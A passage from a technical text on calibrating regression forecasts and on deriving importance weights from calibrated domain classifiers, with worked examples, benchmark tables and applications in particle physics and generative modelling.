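$$P\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

When a forecaster is calibrated, the outcome falls below the forecast's 95% quantile in 95% of cases and below its 5% quantile in 5%, so the interval between them contains the outcome 90% of the time. Equivalently, $U = F_X(Y)$, the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If too many values of $U$ are close to 0 or 1, the forecast distributions are too narrow, and if too many are close to 0.5, they are too wide.

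The probability in this definition is an average over all inputs, so a forecaster that ignores the input and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes is calibrated, like the model that outputs 0.5 for every dog and cat. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness, as the average variance of the forecast distributions.

### The recalibration algorithm

Their method corrects the forecasts of a trained model with a single increasing function $R$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$:

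1. For each held-out case $t$, compute $u_t = F_t(y_t)$, the forecast's cumulative probability at the actual outcome.
2. For each $u_t$, count the fraction of held-out cases whose value is no larger. Call this fraction $\hat P(u_t)$.
3. Fit a non-decreasing function $R$ to the pairs $(u_t, \hat P(u_t))$, for example by isotonic regression.
4. For a new forecast $F$, use $R(F(y))$ in place of $F(y)$. The new $p$-quantile is the raw quantile at the level where $R$ equals $p$.

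With unlimited data, $R(p)$ is the true probability that $U \le p$. If $R$ is continuous and strictly increasing, the recalibrated forecast is calibrated, because

$$P\big(R(U) \le p\big) = P\big(U \le R^{-1}(p)\big) = R\big(R^{-1}(p)\big) = p.$$

Suppose a shop's daily sales are normally distributed around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of 10, but the model reports a standard deviation of 5. On a day with a mean of 100, its 90% interval runs from 91.8 to 108.2. This is only 0.82 true standard deviations on each side, so it covers about 59% of outcomes. The recalibration map is

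$$R(p) = \Phi\big(\tfrac12\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It gives $R(0.95) = 0.795$, so only 79.5% of outcomes fall below the raw 95% quantile. To find a value that 95% of outcomes fall below, one has to go up to the raw 99.95% quantile, because $R(0.9995) = 0.95$. That quantile is 116.5, and the recalibrated 90% interval runs from 83.5 to 116.5, which is correct.

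The held-out data are plentiful enough to estimate even the 99.95% level. About 50 of the 1,000 held-out days have a $u_t$ above 0.9995, whereas a calibrated forecast would have fewer than one on average.

The method also has a finite-sample guarantee. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, state it for a version of the map that divides the counts by $n+1$ instead of $n$, the number of held-out cases. With this version, the probability that a new outcome falls below the recalibrated $p$-quantile is within $1/(n+1)$ of $p$. This probability is an average over both the held-out sample and the new case. The result comes from conformal prediction, a way of building intervals with guaranteed coverage.

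### Experiments with the algorithm

To score calibration, Kuleshov and colleagues choose several levels $p_j$, find the fraction $\hat p_j$ of test outcomes that fall below their forecast $p_j$-quantiles, and add up the squared gaps $(p_j - \hat p_j)^2$. For example, the shop forecaster whose forecasts have half the true standard deviation scores 0.113 at the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

They tested Bayesian linear regression and an approximately Bayesian neural network on eight datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. They estimated the network's uncertainty with dropout, switching off random units and measuring how much the predictions varied. Each dataset had between 194 and 8,192 examples, with a quarter used for testing, and the results are averages over five random splits. The table shows the sum of squared gaps before and after recalibration.

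| Dataset | Linear regression, before | After | Neural network, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 |

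Recalibration lowered the network's error on all eight datasets, with the largest drop on "auto", from 0.205 to 0.017. The recalibrated network also had a lower error on every dataset than two popular alternatives, concrete dropout (which tunes the dropout rate during training) and deep ensembles (which average several networks). For linear regression, recalibration lowered the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on "mpg" and "bank".

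Small differences in this table mean little, because the score is a plugin estimate with the upward bias described in the previous section. At the nine levels above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster tested on 100 cases would score about 0.017 on average. The "mpg" dataset has about 400 cars, so its test sets have about 100, and a rise of 0.004 could easily be noise. Fitting $R$ on the training data may also have caused the two increases. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so fitting $R$ on the training data can make the intervals too narrow. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend using separate data, but they fitted $R$ on the training data and saw no significant overfitting.

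The method also worked on larger problems. For a network that estimates the depth of each pixel in a photograph, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.024 without affecting accuracy. A recurrent network forecast daily sales of a grocery item in four stores. Its 90% intervals missed most of the actual values before recalibration and contained about 90% of them afterward.

An agent then used the grocery forecasts to model demand in a simulated ordering problem. It planned orders 14 days ahead for an item that spoils after five days, costs \$1.29 and sells for \$1.99. Its total profit, averaged over the stores, was \$61,690 with recalibrated forecasts, \$60,894 with a deep ensemble and \$60,082 with concrete dropout. The gains of 1.3% and 2.7% are modest, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of recalibration because it includes no result for the same network without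 recalibration.

### Random uncertainty can pass the test

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, object that almost any forecaster can be made to pass this test, even if its predicted uncertainty is unrelated to its errors.

For example, suppose the true standard deviation is always 1, but the forecaster flips a coin and reports either 0.5 or 2. After recalibration, the 90% interval extends 1.28 on each side of the mean when the forecaster reports 0.5, and 5.13 when the forecaster reports 2. The narrow intervals cover 80% of outcomes and the wide ones almost 100%. Average coverage is therefore 90%, as required, and it is also correct at every other level. But outcomes fall outside the narrow intervals 20% of the time, twice the expected 10%.

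A classifier that chose between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 by flipping a coin would fail the calibration test for classifiers. The true frequency would be the same after both outputs, so at least one would be wrong. That test checks each output separately, using only the cases that received it, while the quantile test averages over all cases.

Levi and colleagues also show that the problem lies in the definition, not in the recalibration step. In their example, the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The forecast's width is $|z|$, where $z$ is a standard normal number drawn independently of the outcome. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers has a standard Cauchy distribution, so $U$ is exactly uniform. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated before any recalibration, even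 though its widths are random.

They found the same in experiments. In a simulation, the true standard deviation varied with the input between 0.1 and 1, while the forecasts used random values between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 cases, the forecasts passed the quantile test almost perfectly. An object detector's recalibrated forecasts of where an object's edges lie did too, even though the part of the network that produced the uncertainty had never been trained.

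The objection is correct, but it applies only to quantile calibration used on its own. In the coin example, the recalibrated 90% intervals extend an average of 3.2 on each side, almost twice the 1.64 that a constant, correct standard deviation would give. A measure of sharpness or a proper scoring rule would detect this excess width. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the recalibration method gives good results when the original uncertainty is informative.

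### Calibrating the variance

Levi and colleagues propose a definition closer to the one for classifiers. If the forecast has mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, they require

$$E\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2 \mid \sigma(X) = \sigma\big] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

Among all cases with a reported standard deviation of 2, for example, the mean squared error should be 4. To test this, they sort the cases by $\sigma$ and divide them into $N$ equal bins. In each bin they compute the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the root of the mean reported variance (RMV). The expected normalised calibration error is

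$$\text{ENCE} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \frac{|\text{RMV}_j - \text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}.$$

To recalibrate, they multiply every standard deviation by one number $s$, by analogy with temperature scaling. For normal forecasts, the value that minimises log loss is given by

$$s^2 = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

For the shop, $s = 2$ corrects the forecasts completely. For the coin-flipping forecaster, $s$ is about 1.46 and the reported values become 0.73 and 2.92. The true value is 1 in both groups, so the ENCE is still 51% and the test detects the random uncertainty. A constant standard deviation of 1 would have an ENCE of 0, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the standard deviations vary between cases.

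They compared both recalibration methods on a detector that locates cars and other objects in road scenes, treating the horizontal position, vertical position, width and height of the bounding box as four separate forecasts. Before recalibration, the ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4%. Scaling by one number reduced it to between 4.7% and 8.4%, and the quantile method of Kuleshov and colleagues reduced it to between 3.9% and 12.6%. Scaling was better for width and height. The quantile method was better for the two positions, even though it was derived from a weaker definition of calibration than the one ENCE tests.

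The variance condition does not check the shape of the distribution. If the errors are strongly skewed, a normal forecast with the right variance passes even though its upper and lower quantiles are wrong. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) also notes that outliers can distort the ENCE. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for medical pulse signals, includes both the ENCE, for models that report a variance, and coverage, for models that report intervals or quantiles.

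The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, trained deep ensembles on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets and ranked the results by 13 measures. On the real data, proper scoring rules formed one group with similar rankings, and measures based on bins or thresholds, including the ENCE and the score of Kuleshov and colleagues, formed another. Rankings from different groups sometimes agreed closely and sometimes were partly reversed. The results on one dataset were among the best by the proper scoring rules and the worst by the threshold measures.

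Some of this disagreement is expected, because a proper scoring rule also rewards sharpness and so favours datasets whose outcomes are easy to predict, even if the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Wibbeke and colleagues therefore also took perfectly calibrated forecasts, distorted them in known ways and checked how each measure responded. They judged the ENCE and a criterion that combines interval width with coverage to be the most dependable. But the ENCE tended to rank the synthetic datasets in the opposite order to most other measures, and an earlier, smaller review had preferred the score of Kuleshov and colleagues. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can therefore make a recalibration method look better than it is.

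### Calibrating the whole distribution

The most demanding reply to the objection is distribution calibration, which Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, define as follows. Among all cases that receive the same forecast distribution, the outcomes must actually have that distribution:

$$P(Y \le y \mid F_X = F) = F(y) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and every forecast } F.$$

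This is the counterpart of canonical calibration for classifiers. It implies quantile calibration, because if the outcome falls below the $p$-quantile a fraction $p$ of the time for each forecast, it also does so on average over all forecasts. It implies the variance condition for the same reason. The reverse does not hold, as the coin-flipping forecaster shows.

Distribution calibration requires a different recalibration map for each forecast, but each forecast usually has only one outcome. Song and colleagues therefore share information between similar forecasts. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs, to predict the three parameters of a recalibration curve from each forecast's mean and variance.

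They illustrate the difference with data scattered around two diverging lines. Linear regression fits one line between them and forecasts a normal distribution centred where few outcomes occur. The forecast quantiles are nearly right on average, so quantile recalibration changes almost nothing. Their method recovers two peaks from the same forecasts.

They also tested four types of model on six real datasets. Quantile recalibration with isotonic regression increased the log loss of ordinary linear regression on five of the six. One reason is that isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives a jagged density that log loss penalizes heavily. The Gaussian process method usually reduced log loss.

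*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) proposes a simpler method. It summarises each forecast by nine of its quantiles and trains a small network to predict the outcome's distribution from them. For each quantile level $p$, the training loss is the distance between the outcome and the predicted quantile, multiplied by $p$ when the outcome lies above the quantile and by $1-p$ when it lies below. This quantile loss is a proper scoring rule.

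Using a proper loss leads to a guarantee. The expected loss of the recalibrated forecast splits into three terms, none of which is negative for the quantile loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration error} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{loss of the best possible recalibration}.$$

The grouping loss arises when the map gives the same output to forecasts that should have received different ones. If the small network comes within $\delta$ of the best possible recalibration, the first two terms sum to at most $\delta$, so the calibration error is also at most $\delta$. The best recalibration is at least as good as leaving the forecasts unchanged, so the loss can exceed the original model's by at most $\delta$. The guarantee covers the total loss but not sharpness, which will probably decrease if the original forecasts were overconfident. The guarantee also assumes that the network estimates the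 distribution well, which is plausible with nine inputs and enough data.

Kuleshov and Deshpande tested three types of model on eight datasets, holding out at most 500 examples for recalibration. Their method had the lowest quantile loss, or tied for it, in 21 of the 24 comparisons with the original model and the two earlier methods. Quantile recalibration sometimes made the loss much worse. For a deep ensemble on the "mpg" dataset, it raised the loss from 3.55 to 5.20, while the new method gave 3.53.

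The largest improvement was for linear regression on a dataset of yacht designs, where the quantile loss fell from 2.43 to 0.35 and the mean absolute error from 6.17 to 0.90. A straight line fits those data badly, so the average outcome differs systematically from the predicted mean. Distribution calibration requires the predicted means to be right as well as the widths, so recalibration corrected both.

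### Calibration during training

All these methods adjust a finished model. Dheur and Ben Taieb instead include quantile recalibration in the training itself. For each small batch of training examples, they compute the values $u_t$ and a smooth version of the map $R$, and then adjust the network's weights to reduce the log loss of the recalibrated forecast. If $f$ is the density of the raw forecast and $r$ is the slope of $R$, this loss is

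$$-\log f(y_t) - \log r(u_t).$$

Training can therefore leave some of the network's errors for the map to correct. The network's raw forecasts may even become less calibrated, since only the combination of network and map has to be good. The finite-sample guarantee still requires a final recalibration on separate data after training.

In a comparison on 57 datasets, this training gave a significantly lower log loss than ordinary training followed by recalibration. The advantage was greatest when the network could output only a single normal distribution, as one would expect, since the map then supplies shapes that the network cannot. The two methods were about equally well calibrated and did not differ significantly in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier score over all thresholds for the outcome. Each training step took nearly twice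 as long with the new method. The method aims only at quantile calibration, so Levi and colleagues' objection still applies to its calibration test, although the log loss penalises random widths.

### What a single map leaves uncorrected

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the averaging problem also occurs in practice. It tests 14 networks, pretrained on many time series and used on new ones without further training, on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. The errors in the table are average absolute gaps at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The shop forecaster would score 0.099 on this measure. "Pooled" combines all forecasts, "by horizon" treats each number of steps ahead separately, and "by predicted value" also groups cases with similar predicted quantiles. The last column covers only the 42 combinations with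 enough data for recalibration.

| Model | Pooled | By horizon | By predicted value | Change in pooled error after isotonic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 | −12% |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 | −16% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 | −40% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 | −62% |
| Sundial-Base | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 | −58% |

Sundial's nominal 80% interval contained only 40% of the outcomes. The models with the largest pooled errors gained the most from recalibration, because their intervals were wrong in the same way almost everywhere. On one traffic dataset, recalibration raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

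Over all 14 models, isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37%, the error measured by horizon by 19% and the error measured by predicted value by 15%. A single map cannot correct errors in opposite directions. Suppose that 80% of outcomes fall below the forecast 90% quantile one hour ahead, and 100% do so one day ahead. The pooled figure is 90%, as it should be, but each horizon is off by 10 percentage points. Raising the quantile until the hourly forecasts are right leaves the daily ones at 100%, so the average error is still 5 points. The paper proves that, in general, no single map can reduce the error averaged over horizons to less than half of the error that pooling had hidden.

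Errors that depend on the predicted value can matter even more. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, although the model looked well calibrated overall. Its predicted peaks were too high, but opposite errors at low predicted values cancelled this out in the average. Recalibration left this pattern almost unchanged. Correcting it would require a recalibration map that depends on the forecast, as in distribution calibration methods.

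A related problem arises when only some outcomes matter. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, studied hourly electricity prices in Germany, which are occasionally negative when generation exceeds demand. They divide the outcomes into ranges, such as negative prices and four ranges of non-negative ones. They apply quantile recalibration to the part of the forecast distribution within each range, then rescale the probabilities of the ranges to match how often each one occurs. The calibration errors below are sums of squared gaps, and lower values are better in every column.

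| Method | CRPS | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Wessel and Allen | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The original forecasts were already almost perfectly calibrated overall, but they overstated the severity of negative prices. Quantile recalibration corrects only overall calibration, which this error barely affected because negative prices occurred in only 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. The new method nearly eliminated the error but slightly worsened the CRPS. In theory, distribution calibration would also have solved the problem, since it implies calibration within every range of outcomes. The method of Kuleshov and Deshpande is designed to achieve distribution calibration, but it doubled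 the error for negative prices, perhaps because there were so few examples of them.

Wessel and Allen refitted their maps every week, using the previous six months of forecasts. The results for the time-series models suggest why this is useful. Maps fitted on the earliest part of each series reduced the models' pooled error by 37%, compared with 67% for maps fitted on random points throughout the series. A map fitted on the past is less accurate if the relation between forecasts and outcomes has changed since then.

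## Importance weights from a calibrated domain classifier

The importance weight $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ depends on two unknown densities. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, warn that estimating the densities separately and dividing can be unstable and gets harder as the number of input variables grows. A domain classifier, which learns to tell target inputs from source inputs, gives the ratio without estimating either density.

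### From odds to weights

Pool $n_{\text{source}}$ source inputs with $n_{\text{target}}$ target inputs, and label each one with the dataset it came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pooled input at $x$ came from the target is

$$c(x) = \frac{n_{\text{target}}\,p_t(x)}{n_{\text{target}}\,p_t(x) + n_{\text{source}}\,p_s(x)}.$$

Dividing $c(x)$ by $1-c(x)$ cancels the denominator, which leaves the density ratio multiplied by the ratio of sample sizes. Therefore

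$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

In the earlier pneumonia example, half the source patients and 80% of the target patients are over 60. With 10,000 source patients and 2,000 target patients, the pool contains 5,000 younger source patients and 400 younger target patients. The probability that a younger patient is from the target is 400/5,400, or 0.074, and the odds are 0.08. Multiplying the odds by 10,000/2,000 gives a weight of 0.4, as before. For an older patient, the odds are 1,600/5,000 = 0.32, and the weight is 1.6.

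Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so ordinary training pushes the classifier's output toward this probability. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, call the conversion of a classifier's odds into a density ratio the likelihood-ratio trick. The conversion is exact only for the best possible classifier, which a real network approximates.

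The domain labels require no annotation, because the source dataset of each input is already known. An engineer can therefore hold out inputs from both datasets, measure the domain classifier's calibration and fit a recalibration map, even if the target has no class labels.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

A classifier can rank inputs perfectly from the most source-like to the most target-like and still give badly wrong weights if its probabilities are miscalibrated. With equal numbers of source and target samples, an input that the classifier assigns probability $c$ of coming from the target gets weight $c/(1-c)$, which is 19 at $c = 0.95$ and 99 at $c = 0.99$. The slope of this function is $1/(1-c)^2$, so small errors in $c$ matter most near 1. Raising $c$ by 0.01 changes the weight from 1 to 1.04 at $c = 0.5$, but from 19 to 24 at $c = 0.95$.

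When the true probability is near 1, an error that hardly changes the log loss can change the weight a lot. If the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.95, the expected loss rises by 0.025 and the weight is about a fifth of what it should be. If the true probability is 0.5 and the classifier outputs 0.6, the expected loss rises by almost as much, 0.020, but the weight is only 1.5 times what it should be.

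Even a proven bound on calibration error can leave large weights uncertain. With 20,000 cases and 22 bins, Gupta and Ramdas's result for histogram binning guarantees that every output is within 0.06 of its true frequency. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a weight between 0.79 and 1.27. An output of 0.95 corresponds to a weight of at least 8, with no upper limit, because the true frequency could be 1.

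When the source and target samples are the same size, the logit of $c$ is the logarithm of the weight, so an overconfident network that multiplies all its logits by a factor $a$ gives $w^a$ instead of $w$. With $a = 2$, the patients' weights of 0.4 and 1.6 become 0.16 and 2.56. When these weights are divided by their sum, the estimated pneumonia rate in the target is 47.6%, while the true rate is 42%.

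Temperature scaling corrects this error, since dividing the logits by $T$ raises the weights to the power $1/T$. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, call this operation "flattening" and replace $w$ by $w^\alpha$. Flattening with $\alpha = 0.5$ is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 2$. If the samples are unequal in size, the two results differ by a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum.

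An engineer fits $T$ to held-out domain labels so that the probabilities match observed frequencies, whereas Grover and colleagues propose $\alpha$ as a compromise between bias and variance, with $\alpha = 0$ giving equal weights and $\alpha = 1$ the original ones. Flattening weights that are already correct introduces an error. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct weights of 0.4 and 1.6 become 0.63 and 1.26, and the estimated pneumonia rate is 36.7%, between the source's 30% and the target's 42%. Flattening may still be worthwhile if a few large weights would otherwise make the estimate too noisy.

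### What calibration guarantees

Calibration does not make every weight correct. It ensures that each weight is correct on average among the inputs that share a score. Let $q$ be a possible value of $c(X)$, and let $g_t(q)$ and $g_s(q)$ be the densities of the scores in the target and the source. If the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data, a fraction $q$ of the inputs with score $q$ come from the target. Applying Bayes' rule to the score instead of the input gives

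$$\hat w(q) = \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{g_t(q)}{g_s(q)} = E_s[w(X)\mid c(X)=q].$$

The last step uses the importance-weighting identity, under which the target share of any range of scores equals the source mean of $w(X)$, with $w(X)$ counted as zero outside that range. For example, if a range contains 2% of the source inputs and 10% of the target inputs, the true weights of its source inputs average 5. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact for any division of the inputs into cells, where a cell's target share divided by its source share is the average true weight of its source inputs.

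This average determines how far a weighted mean can go wrong. Let $h(X,Y)$ be the quantity of interest, such as a model's loss or a patient's diagnosis. Under covariate shift, its target mean is $E_s[w h]$, and the estimate is $E_s[\hat w h]$. Within one score level, the mean of $w h$ is the product of the two means plus their covariance. The estimated weight is constant there and equals the mean of $w$, so it reproduces the product and misses the covariance:

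$$E_t[h] - E_s[\hat w\,h] = E_s\big[\operatorname{Cov}_s(w, h \mid c(X))\big].$$

The covariance is zero and the estimate is exact if $h$ depends only on the score, or if the true weight is uncorrelated with $h$ within each score level.

Suppose now that the target's older patients also smoke more than the source's, and that the domain classifier uses only age.

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | True weight | Weight from age alone | Pneumonia rate |
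|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Older, non-smoking | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Older, smoking | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 70% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated because its weight for older patients, 1.6, is the average of the true weights for the two smoking groups, 0.8 and 2.4. Its weights raise the estimated pneumonia rate from the source's 30% to 42%, but the true target rate is 50%. Among older patients, the covariance between the true weight and pneumonia is 0.16. Older patients make up half the source, so the estimate is too low by half of 0.16, or 8 percentage points. If the groups had differed in handedness instead of smoking, and handedness were unrelated to pneumonia, weighting by age alone would have given the correct rate.

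In the extreme case, the classifier outputs the same probability for every input. It is calibrated if that probability equals the target's share of the pooled data, but then every weight is 1. Weighting therefore corrects nothing, and the error is the full difference between source and target. A domain classifier needs to be sharp as well as calibrated, as the classifier of dogs and cats did.

Coarse weights have the advantage of varying less. The effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For 1,000 source patients, it is about 735 with the weights from age alone and 595 with the true weights. Averaging weights within score levels cannot increase their variance, so a calibrated but imperfect classifier introduces some bias but reduces noise.

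Calibrated weights also average 1 over the source whenever the source covers the target. Dividing weights by their mean makes them average 1 but does not make them calibrated. In the original example, weights of 0.8 for younger patients and 1.2 for older patients average 1, but they give a pneumonia rate of 34% instead of the correct 42%.

### Calibrated likelihood ratios in physics

Particle physicists face the same problem when they compare theories. A simulator can generate collision events under either of two hypotheses, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, but it cannot compute the probability density of an observed event. Physicists need the ratio of the two densities, because it gives the most powerful test between the hypotheses.

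Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove that a single score can replace the whole event. If $s(x)$ always rises, or always falls, as the true ratio rises, then

$$\frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)}{p(x\mid\theta_1)} = \frac{p(s(x)\mid\theta_0)}{p(s(x)\mid\theta_1)}.$$

All events with the same score have the same density ratio, so averaging the ratio over them leaves it unchanged. The network therefore only has to rank events correctly by their ratio, and calibration can then convert the scores into ratios. This requires estimating two densities of a one-dimensional score, which is much easier than estimating densities of whole events. Cranmer and colleagues estimate them with histograms of the scores under each hypothesis, and mention isotonic regression as an alternative.

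Their result also shows that when the order is wrong, some events with different ratios share a score, and calibration returns the average ratio for each score. Cranmer and colleagues write that the test may then lose power but remains valid. A confidence interval may be wider than necessary, but it still contains the true value as often as it should. This holds only if the calibration is accurate and the simulator describes the real experiment.

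They tested the method on problems with known exact ratios. In one, they simulated data from a mixture of three normal distributions and estimated the share of one component, whose true value was 5%. Ratios calibrated with histograms were closer to the exact ones than the raw odds from the same classifier, so this comparison isolates the effect of calibration. They show the comparison only as curves, without a summary number. Splitting the problem into comparisons between pairs of components improved the ratios further. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the resulting estimates of the share were unbiased and varied about as much as estimates from the exact likelihood.

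Cranmer and colleagues used a five-dimensional problem to show how to check ratios when the truth is unknown. They compared a classifier that was poorly trained but well calibrated, one that was well trained but poorly calibrated, and one that was good in both respects. One check is to vary the reference hypothesis in the denominator, which should not change the conclusion. The likelihood curve clearly depended on the reference when the classifier was poorly trained. It also moved when the classifier was poorly calibrated, but by no more than the large random noise in the calibration would explain.

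The other check carries over directly to distribution shift. It consists of weighting the source sample and training a new classifier to tell it from the target sample. If the weights are right, the two samples have the same distribution and the new classifier can do no better than chance. It did better than chance when the weights came from either of the faulty classifiers. When training and calibration were both good, it performed almost the same as with the true ratios. A weak classifier would also fail to separate the samples, so one should first confirm that the new classifier can separate them without the weights.

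Physicists now use learned ratios in measurements at the Large Hadron Collider. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) describes how ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, does this. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the $H^*\rightarrow ZZ\rightarrow 4\ell$ decay channel* (2024) applies the method to Higgs bosons produced far from their usual mass. It estimates the signal strength, which is the rate of these events relative to the Standard Model's prediction.

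To check calibration at the score level, the ATLAS physicists compared the network's ratios with ratios from histograms at each level of the estimated ratio. They also weighted events simulated at a signal strength of 1.0 to imitate strengths of 0.3 and 1.7, and compared the results with direct simulations. They then trained another network to look for remaining differences, as Cranmer and colleagues had proposed.

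In *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) explain why learning a ratio can be more precise than learning two densities. Sharp peaks, long tails and detector effects appear in both densities and largely cancel in the ratio, leaving a smoother function to learn. Two separately trained density models can each pass many checks on individual variables and still give a biased ratio, because their errors are unrelated. They caution that rescaling a ratio to average 1 does not remove local errors in the classifier. In addition to calibration, they recommend comparing several trained networks and testing the final estimates on independent simulations.

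These further checks matter because even a model that ignores the observation and always returns the prior (the distribution of the parameters before any data) passes such calibration tests, as Dax and colleagues point out.

### Correcting generated data

Grover and colleagues used domain classifiers to correct generative models, which produce artificial images or other data. They treated the generated data as the source and real data as the target. The weight is below 1 for images that the model generates too often and above 1 for those it generates too rarely.

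They began with two generators trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ produces an image one pixel at a time, and SNGAN is trained against a classifier that distinguishes generated images from real ones. They drew 10,000 images from each generator and computed three standard scores of image quality, with and without weights. The Inception score is higher for varied, recognisable images. The Fréchet and kernel Inception distances (FID and KID) compare the features of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The top row gives the scores of real images.

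| Images | Inception score | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 11.09 | 5.20 | 0.008 |
| PixelCNN++, unweighted | 5.16 | 58.70 | 0.196 |
| PixelCNN++, weighted | 6.68 | 55.83 | 0.126 |
| SNGAN, unweighted | 8.33 | 20.40 | 0.094 |
| SNGAN, weighted | 8.57 | 17.29 | 0.073 |

Weighting improved every score, but it closed only 5% to 37% of the gap to the real images' scores for PixelCNN++ and 9% to 24% for SNGAN. Grover and colleagues report average bias reductions of 23.35% and 13.48%, but these figures are average percentage changes in the scores themselves, not shares of the gap closed.

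The next experiment used generated images as extra training data for classifying Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. A classifier trained on the real images alone had an accuracy of 66.03%. Adding generated images with equal weights gave 66.00%, and adding them with importance weights gave 68.18%. The standard errors over five runs were at most 0.4 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on generated images alone gave only 44.8% with importance weights and 44.3% without.

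Better-looking characters mostly got higher weights, but some reasonable images got low ones. One of these had a tiny blurry speck, which may have led the domain classifier to label the image as artificial. If real images never contain such a speck, the low weight can be correct as a density ratio but still unhelpful for a task in which the speck is irrelevant.

Grover and colleagues also estimated how well a control policy would perform on a simulated robot without running it there. They used data recorded from another policy to train a network that predicts the robot's next state. Because the network's errors accumulate over a run of 100 steps, they weighted each predicted run by the product of the weights of its 100 steps. The table compares the estimates with the policy's true total reward.

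| Task | True reward | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 |

They report that weighting reduced the root mean squared error by 50.25% over the three tasks. The gap between the average estimate and the true reward shrank by 83% for Swimmer, but by only 37% for HalfCheetah and 17% for HumanoidStandup. Errors in the weights compound when the weights are multiplied. If every weight along a run is 2% too high, the run's total weight is about seven times too large.

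These experiments support weighting by a classifier's odds, but they do not show how much of the gain depends on calibration. They compare results with and without weights, and every domain classifier was the same kind of network trained with log loss. Grover and colleagues found that their classifiers were well calibrated without recalibration, which they attribute to the simplicity of a two-class task. They did not repeat the experiments with miscalibrated or recalibrated classifiers.

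Their calibration check also used only 10 bins. The bin for probabilities from 0.9 to 1 can hold weights as different as 10 and 99, so large errors in the weights can cancel inside it.

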